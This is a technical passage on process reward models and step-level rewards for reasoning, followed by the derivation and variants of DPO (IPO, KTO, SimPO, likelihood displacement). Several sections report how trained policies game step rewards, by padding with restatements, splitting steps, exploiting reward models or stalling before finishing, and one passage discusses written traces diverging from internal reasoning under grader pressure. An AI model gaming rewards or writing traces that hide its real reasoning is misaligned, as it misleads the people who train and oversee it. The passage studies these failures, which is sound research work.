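That similarity may not hold elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues also initialised the process reward model from the outcome reward model, so the two were not fully independent. The trace error rates are also imprecise. They come from 200 solutions per model, and the 3.4% figure ranges from 0% to 6.8% depending on whether both raters or only one must mark an error for it to count.

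The scores were also useful for deciding which problems to answer. When the SFT policy with the process reward model skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Step labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and far more labels. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that are considerably harder than those in GSM8K. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

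The researchers chose most of these solutions because each reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model, which must therefore have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. If four steps get 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, the solution scores 0.36, mostly because of the doubtful third step. This method penalises long solutions. Fifty steps at 0.98 each also give 0.36, even though no single step looks doubtful.

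Lightman and colleagues tested the models by having each one choose from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The three methods ranked in the same order on just over 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

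These figures measure how well each reward model selects solutions from a fixed policy. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning, so their experiment does not show that training with step scores produces a better policy. The two reward models were also trained on different solutions, with about ten times as many for the outcome model.

To remove this difference, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them. Training on step labels gave better selection at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large model than from a checker, because the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Ordinary outcome training is therefore weaker partly because some labels are wrong, and partly because the labels don't show where a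 solution failed.

The result does not necessarily conflict with that of Uesato and colleagues. In the small-scale experiment, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which resembles the comparison on GSM8K. The benefit grew with more step labels. However, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

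### Step labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is slow and needs people who can follow the mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a language model that finishes partial solutions. Given a solution up to step $s$, this "completer" writes $N$ continuations, and a checker marks their final answers. If $m$ of them are correct, the possible labels are

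$$\text{soft}(s)=\frac{m}{N},\qquad \text{hard}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & m\ge 1\\ 0 & m=0.\end{cases}$$

If three of eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. If all eight continuations from the next step fail, both labels for that step are 0, which suggests that the step contains the mistake.

The resulting reward model, Math-Shepherd, was trained on about 440,000 solutions, using hard labels based on eight continuations per step. On 160 GSM8K steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and a 70-billion-parameter completer, but accuracy fell with more continuations. For example, if the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of being labelled good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. The soft label would instead approach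 0.1 as the number of continuations grows. Even so, reward models trained on soft labels were no better at selecting solutions than models trained on hard labels.

Both labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. The false line in Trace C would get a high score because the multiplication after it still gives 12. The score also depends on the completer. A weak completer can give a correct step a low label because it cannot solve the rest of the problem, and a strong one can give a mistaken step a high label because it corrects the mistake.

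Wang, Li and colleagues also used their reward model for reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues did not do. They applied PPO to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured the accuracy of one response per problem.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| SFT, then fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
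| SFT, then PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| SFT, then PPO with Math-Shepherd's step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The order was the same for a second 7-billion-parameter model, where the two PPO runs differed by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. Step scores therefore helped training, though by less than PPO itself did.

The Math-Shepherd reward model lost its advantage over majority voting after it was used to train the policy with PPO. Before PPO, using it to choose from 256 solutions gave 37.3% on the 500-problem MATH test, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Small reward models also did worse than majority voting when used to choose among solutions from a much larger policy.

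Generating eight continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), researchers at Google reduced the computation by searching for the first mistake. They first tested a point halfway through the solution. If continuations from there still reached the correct answer, the mistake came later, and the search moved to the second half. Finding the mistake in a 32-step solution takes about five tests this way instead of 32.

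The researchers collected over 1.5 million step labels in this way. A reward model trained on them, combined with voting, raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the 500-problem MATH test. Voting usually improves accuracy on its own, so the step scores probably account for only part of that gain.

### Turning step scores into a training reward

*DeepSeekMath* compares outcome and process supervision under GRPO. Outcome supervision is the ordinary form of GRPO, with one score per solution. For process supervision, the reward model scores each step, and training normalises these scores using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

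$$A_{i,t}=\sum_{j\,\ge\,\text{step}(t)}\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf R)}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in solution $i$, and $\mathbf R$ contains all the step scores. A token gets credit for later steps because it may have helped make them possible.

With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process supervision outperformed outcome supervision on both GSM8K and MATH, although the paper shows the margin only in plots. The reward models' training data came from checking final answers, as in Math-Shepherd, so the benefit came from spreading the reward over the steps, without additional human judgement. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% older data, improved results further, mostly in the first round.

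Summing the scores rewards padding. Suppose the group's step scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A solution begins by restating the question, which scores 0.9, and then attempts the hard part, which scores 0.5. The normalised scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to an advantage of 1.0 for the tokens in the restatement. If the policy adds three more restatements before the attempt and the group's average stays about the same, the first restatement's advantage rises to 5.5, while the attempt's stays at −0.5. Training therefore pushes the policy towards restating the problem instead of trying to solve it.

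*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this failure in practice. The reward model gave higher scores to steps that looked like thinking than to steps that attempted a solution, and summing the scores widened the gap, until the policy produced thinking-like steps without solving anything. The paper instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps. In the example above, the restatements would then get −0.5 however many there were, because the weak attempt has the lowest score.

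Averaging step scores creates a different loophole, since a policy can raise the average by adding more correct steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 0.75, but splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.95 without fixing the mistake.

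Correcting for the number of steps can lead the policy to use too few steps. *Stop Summation* describes a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps. The policy responded by putting everything into one very long step, which left the process reward model with only one step to score.

Changing the formula does not remove errors in the scores. When *ScalePRM* rewarded only the verdict on the whole solution, policies trained against process reward models exploited those models and reached a perfect measured reward within 50 to 100 updates. Training against an outcome reward model progressed smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that adding a process reward model lets a policy game the rewards for steps, even if a checker prevents it from gaming the reward for answers.

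One response is to use step scores only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned process rewards for habits such as inspecting images and reflecting on its work. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a final result.

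Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The average score on three kinds of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. The step rewards made the agent reason longer and reflect more often, but had little effect on its scores.

### Reward models that write an analysis first

The process reward models described so far output only a number for each step. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that such models often fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. Like these critics, a generative reward model writes an analysis before its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or try a counterexample.

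GenPRM (2025) does this for steps in mathematics, and DeepSeek-GRM (2025) does it for questions of any kind. DeepSeek-GRM first writes the principles a good response should satisfy, then criticises each response against them, and finally scores each from 1 to 10. It learned this partly through reinforcement learning, which rewarded scores that agreed with known preferences or correct answers.

Because the model samples its analysis, it can judge the same responses several times and add up the scores. Two responses that tie at 7 in one judgement might total 30 and 27 over four. Repeated judgements improved DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy, and a second reward model could improve it further by filtering out poor analyses. Developers can therefore use more computation to get a more careful judgement on open-ended tasks, where no program can decide correctness. However, as with an ensemble of reward models,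 a policy can find responses that all the judgements overrate.

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria. Developers can instead supply them as a rubric, a list of requirements that are each worth a set number of points. Suppose a rubric for medical advice on chest pain gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, three for naming the warning signs and two for plain language. A response that meets the first and last requirements earns seven points out of ten, or 0.7. A language model must still judge whether the response meets each requirement, but these judgements are narrower than judging the advice as a whole. The weakness is that a policy earns no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

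Rubrics can also help on problems that have a checker, because the checker tests only the final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* trained a reward model to grade whole traces from 0 to 1 against rubrics specific to each problem. Reinforcement learning with these grades reduced miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

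Proofs are harder to grade because they have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a grader that looks for flaws in a proof and then gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal error. During training, the grader's reward depends on how close its grade is to an expert's. If the expert gives 0.5 and the grader gives 1, the grader's reward is 0.5.

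A grader can earn full reward by giving a bad proof a score of 0 for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds a second grader, which checks whether the flaws the first grader reports exist and justify its grade. Training multiplies the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so a correct grade with an invented reason earns little or nothing.

The policy then trains against the grader. It writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, which carry 76% and 24% of the reward's weight. If the proof deserves a score of 0, claiming that it is perfect earns nothing, while accurately identifying its flaws earns up to 0.24. Fixing the flaws earns more, because it also raises the proof's score.

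As the policy's proofs became harder to grade, the researchers ran many analyses of each proof and checked the reported flaws. In the last rounds, this process replaced expert labels. Using a lot of computation at test time, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This is the strongest evidence here that a learned judge can support training where no checker exists, although competition proofs have clearer standards than most writing.

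Rewarding the judge's analysis can also go wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a generative reward model partly by comparing its critiques with human ones. When the comparison measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model produced far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also counted irrelevant points, but in long runs the model kept repeating the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, as with the video-editing agent. The researchers then told the language model comparing the critiques to check for repetition first.

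Other 2026 work extends step-level judgement to tasks outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a reward model to judge each step of a laboratory protocol, identify the type of error and give a separate verdict on the whole protocol. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative reward model for systems that search for documents while they reason. The reward model judges whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. Its scores help to build preference pairs and train the policy.

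A program can sometimes do part of the judging. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each operation declares its input and output types, and a checker enforces them at every step. This check needs no step labels, but it covers only a step's form, so a bad idea can still pass. *VeriGate* (2026) instead keeps a reward model for the steps but uses a verifier to gate its influence, because policies trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the reward model's biases.

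### What rewarding the steps does to them

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate, because it directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. They also expect it to produce reasoning that is easier to interpret. Their experiment could not test this, because they did not train a policy on the reward model's scores.

Uesato and colleagues trained the SFT policy further with reinforcement learning on final answers. Its final-answer error under majority voting fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. The rise is not statistically significant, but the reasoning did not improve along with the answers. They expect a wider gap between answers and reasoning outside mathematics, because a false step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, while manipulating a user can lead to a better rating.

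An assistant rewarded for the user's overall satisfaction, for example, could raise its reward by steering people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their wishes does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. However, people must then understand each step well enough to judge it, which rules out some effective strategies that they cannot follow. Judging a computer chip design by its measured power use and area, for instance, takes much less expertise than assessing every layout decision.

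Endorsing the text of a trace also does not validate the computation behind it. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activations and that the written steps need not describe it. Pressure on the trace could make this worse by teaching a policy to write what a grader rewards while its reasoning stays the same. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders are not shown the trace during training.

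## How DPO replaces the reward model with a loss on pairs

DPO replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with a single stage of supervised training on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the known formula for the policy that maximises the same KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, the objective is to maximise

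$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

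This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

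The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model solves the face-mask problem 30% of the time and a checker rewards correct responses with 1 and incorrect ones with 0. With $\beta=1$, each correct response's probability is multiplied by 2.72 before rescaling. The normalising constant is $0.3\times2.72+0.7\approx1.52$, so the share of correct responses rises to 54%. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the share exceeds 99.9%.

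The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. That allows about $10^{51}$ different responses of just ten tokens.

### From rewards to a loss on the policy

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

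$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the log ratio is 0.58 for correct responses and −0.42 for incorrect ones, and $\log Z$ is 0.42. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

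$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

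This is the loss for training a reward model on comparisons, with the score replaced by

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is called the implicit reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people often miss this point: DPO does learn a reward model, and the policy contains it.

Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Adding a function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only by such a function are equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the set produces it. It is unique because if two such rewards differed by $f(x)$,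 one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and the probabilities under both policies can sum to 1 only if $f(x)=0$.

### When the two routes have the same solution

DPO has the same solution as reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning only under certain conditions. One is that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a single reward function underlies all the labels. If labellers usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function exists.

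The policy must also be able to represent $\pi^*$. The derivation allows any distribution over responses, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some of them. $\beta$ must be positive, and the reference model must give every response a nonzero probability so that the log ratios are defined.

Finally, the pairs must cover enough of the possible responses. Suppose every pair compares a careful solution with a careless one, and none includes a bare guess. The DPO loss then has no term for guesses, so training can shift some probability from careless solutions to guesses. Reinforcement learning would sample some of these guesses and score them, though the reward model might score them inaccurately.

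For better coverage, Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When they used a public dataset of responses from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference model.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient, which is therefore

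$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred to the chosen one.

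Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the log ratio of policy to reference probability is +3 for Trace A, the chosen solution to the face-mask problem, and −2 for Trace B, the rejected one. The policy then produces A about 20 times as often as the reference model does, and B about a seventh as often. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, a margin of 0.5. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$, the loss is $-\ln0.62\approx0.47$, and the gradient weight is $1-0.62=0.38$. Other gaps between the two log ratios give these values:

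| Gap between log ratios | Margin at β = 0.1 | Preference probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| +30 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair begins with a weight of 0.50, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better, because the loss doesn't account for the strength of a preference. With $\beta=0.5$, a gap of only 6 reduces the weight to 0.05. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model before the updates fade.

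The weight keeps training from ruining the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues tried training without the weight, just raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a rejected response down forever. On the summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

A trace's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so tiny changes in each token's probability can add up to a large log ratio over a long trace. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, a log ratio of +3 corresponds to making each token about 0.3% more probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected traces' log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen trace becomes less likely, as long as the rejected trace's log ratio falls faster.

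DPO gives every token in a trace the same weight. If the two traces begin with identical text, the gradients for that text cancel, but after the traces diverge, DPO pushes down the probability of everything in the rejected one. In Trace B, that includes the valid multiplication by two days as well as the false addition before it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues), which covers work up to September 2025, describes this as a limitation on long reasoning problems, where one mistake can lead DPO to penalise a whole chain of steps.

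### Memory and generation compared with PPO

DPO's practical appeal is that it needs fewer models and no sampling during training.

| | PPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | Policy and value model | Policy |
| Frozen networks | Reference model and reward model | Reference model, or its stored log-probabilities |
| Text generated during training | A response for every episode | None |
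| Prompts without labels | Usable, because the reward model scores the responses | Not usable |

The reference model never changes, so developers can run it over the dataset once and store two numbers for each pair. Lambert says this halves peak memory compared with a simple implementation that holds both models. When Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) removed the reference model from the training of an 8-billion-parameter policy in *SimPO*, memory use fell by only about 10% and running time by about 20%. The policy probably uses most of the memory because, unlike the frozen reference model, it also needs space for gradients and the optimiser's records.

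Avoiding generation matters more for long traces. A model has to write a 10,000-token trace one token at a time, but it can compute the log-probability of an existing trace in a single parallel pass. However, someone must first generate the pairs. If a developer samples new pairs from the policy for each project, DPO only moves that computation outside the training loop.

DPO's memory advantage is also smaller against newer reinforcement learning methods. GRPO has no value model, and with a checker it needs no reward model either, so it uses only the policy and the reference model, as DPO does.

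DPO's code is short, but finding good settings took time. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, or 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. According to Lambert, DPO spread only after other developers found suitable data and learned that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023, was DPO's first well-known success.

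### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. None of these experiments tested mathematical or coding reasoning.

In the sentiment experiment, the aim was for GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of film review openings. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six pairs from each set. They compared the methods over 22 training runs with different settings, recording the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

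DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had the same objective and better information about the reward, so it must have lost because PPO optimised the objective less well. The result is evidence about how easily each method can be optimised on short texts, and a better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

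For summarisation, the researchers used Reddit posts and human preferences that an earlier project had collected. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO won 57% at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. PPO's results also worsened much more at high temperatures. When the researchers applied the same policies to news articles without further training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%.

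People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred them in 54% when prompted to consider conciseness as well as coverage of the important points, but in 47% when prompted to consider coverage alone. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt that included conciseness for their main results because GPT-4's judgements with it were generally closer to people's.

The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 compared each policy's replies with the replies that people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it did as well as or better than using a reward model to choose the best of 128 samples. The comparison included no working PPO policy, because the researchers could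 not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available one beat the original Pythia model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

In one printed example from this experiment, the DPO policy was asked for 7 plus 2, answered nine, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply was 11, which GPT-4 judged correct and better. A dataset and a judge with such errors are a poor basis for training or testing mathematics, though they can still be useful for measuring helpfulness.

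### Bounded margins, unpaired labels and length

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss. Meng and colleagues tuned and compared several, and found that many were no better than standard DPO. Lambert considers the choice of loss far less important than the starting model and the data. IPO, KTO and SimPO are still useful to know because each addresses a feature of reasoning data.

**IPO.** Identity preference optimisation limits how far training separates a pair. If a checker provides the labels, a correct solution always beats an incorrect one, and the Bradley–Terry model can match a preference of 100% only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as overfitting to the preferences at the expense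 of the KL penalty. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and sets a target for the gap:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, the gap between +3 and −2 in the example above. IPO would stop widening the gap there, and would push the two traces closer together if it grew larger. This limit is useful for long traces, because making each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable adds about 10 to a log ratio. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which IPO avoided overfitting that affected DPO. However, IPO controls only the gap, so both traces can still drift far from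 the reference model. It also did worse than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' training setups on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. The training pairs in those setups were not labelled by checkers, so the comparison did not test IPO where the case for it is strongest.

**KTO.** Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Each response is simply good or bad, which is the kind of label a checker produces. The method takes its full name, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, from two psychologists who modelled how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\rho$ as the log ratio of policy to reference probability, the loss is

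$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb E\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho)) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. These weights can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad responses, which is useful on hard problems where most attempts fail. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses, and their method still outperformed DPO.

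DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, but KTO's gradient shrinks when a log ratio is far from the baseline in either direction. With $\beta=0.1$, a correct trace whose log ratio is 50 below the baseline gets less than a thirtieth of the weight of one at the baseline. A trace of 1,000 tokens can reach that point with an average difference of only 0.05 per token. The smaller gradient protects training from wrong labels, but it can leave little weight on correct solutions that the policy most needs to learn.

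Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned the same SFT model separately with DPO and KTO on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 39.0% before this training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when it used only one response from each pair. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, DPO scored 30.1% and KTO scored 30.9%. The large gain on GSM8K comes from one model and from data that did not focus on mathematics, so it may not carry over to training on reasoning traces. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to reasoning models to make their answers more factual.

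**SimPO.** Meng and colleagues' method replaces the log ratio with the average log-probability per token, $a(y)$, and removes the reference model:

$$a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Without a reference model, summed log-probabilities are hard to compare across traces of different lengths. Suppose a correct trace has 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1, and an incorrect one has 200 tokens with an average of −0.3. The totals are −100 and −60, so the incorrect trace scores higher when log-probabilities are summed, but the correct one scores higher when they are averaged. When Meng and colleagues removed the division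 by length, one policy's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the policy wrote long, repetitive responses.

DPO's reference model partly corrects for length, since a long response has a low probability under both the reference model and the model being trained. But Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They argue that this average is closer to what determines the model's output, because generation does not use a reference model.

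Dividing by length also reduces how much each token in a long rejected trace affects training. A token in a 4,000-token trace contributes a quarter as much to the gradient as it would in a 1,000-token trace, if the pair's weight is the same. SimPO also has no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meng and colleagues observed little drift with a low learning rate and varied data, but they warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its responses get worse. Their main tests covered general instruction following. *MDPO* (2025) later based a loss for mathematical reasoning on SimPO.

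## How the DPO loss can fall while correct reasoning becomes less likely

This example uses one pair of traces and $\beta=0.1$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Before | After | Log ratio of policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen trace | −40 | −45 | −5 |
| Rejected trace | −42 | −65 | −23 |

The gap between the log ratios is 18, so the margin is 1.8 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.15. Yet the chosen trace is about 148 times less likely than before, since $e^5\approx148$. The loss fell only because the probability of the rejected trace dropped by a much larger factor.

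Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. Because probabilities sum to 1, other responses must gain the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In mathematics, the probability could go to another correct solution or to a wrong one.

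### Why both traces can fall together

Changes of +9 and −9 would give the same gap, and so the same loss, as −5 and −23. Which of these happens depends on how far an update to one trace also affects the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step on this pair changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

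The gap therefore grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen trace becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the log-probability of the chosen trace changes by −1 and that of the rejected trace by −3.

Two attempts at the same problem tend to have similar gradients because they share most of their tokens. Traces A and B of the face-mask problem both contain "masks a day" and "masks in two days". DPO pushes the probability of these words up after the correct multiplication and down after the false addition. The network's internal states are similar in the two contexts, so the pushes partly cancel. If the downward push is stronger, the correct trace becomes less likely.

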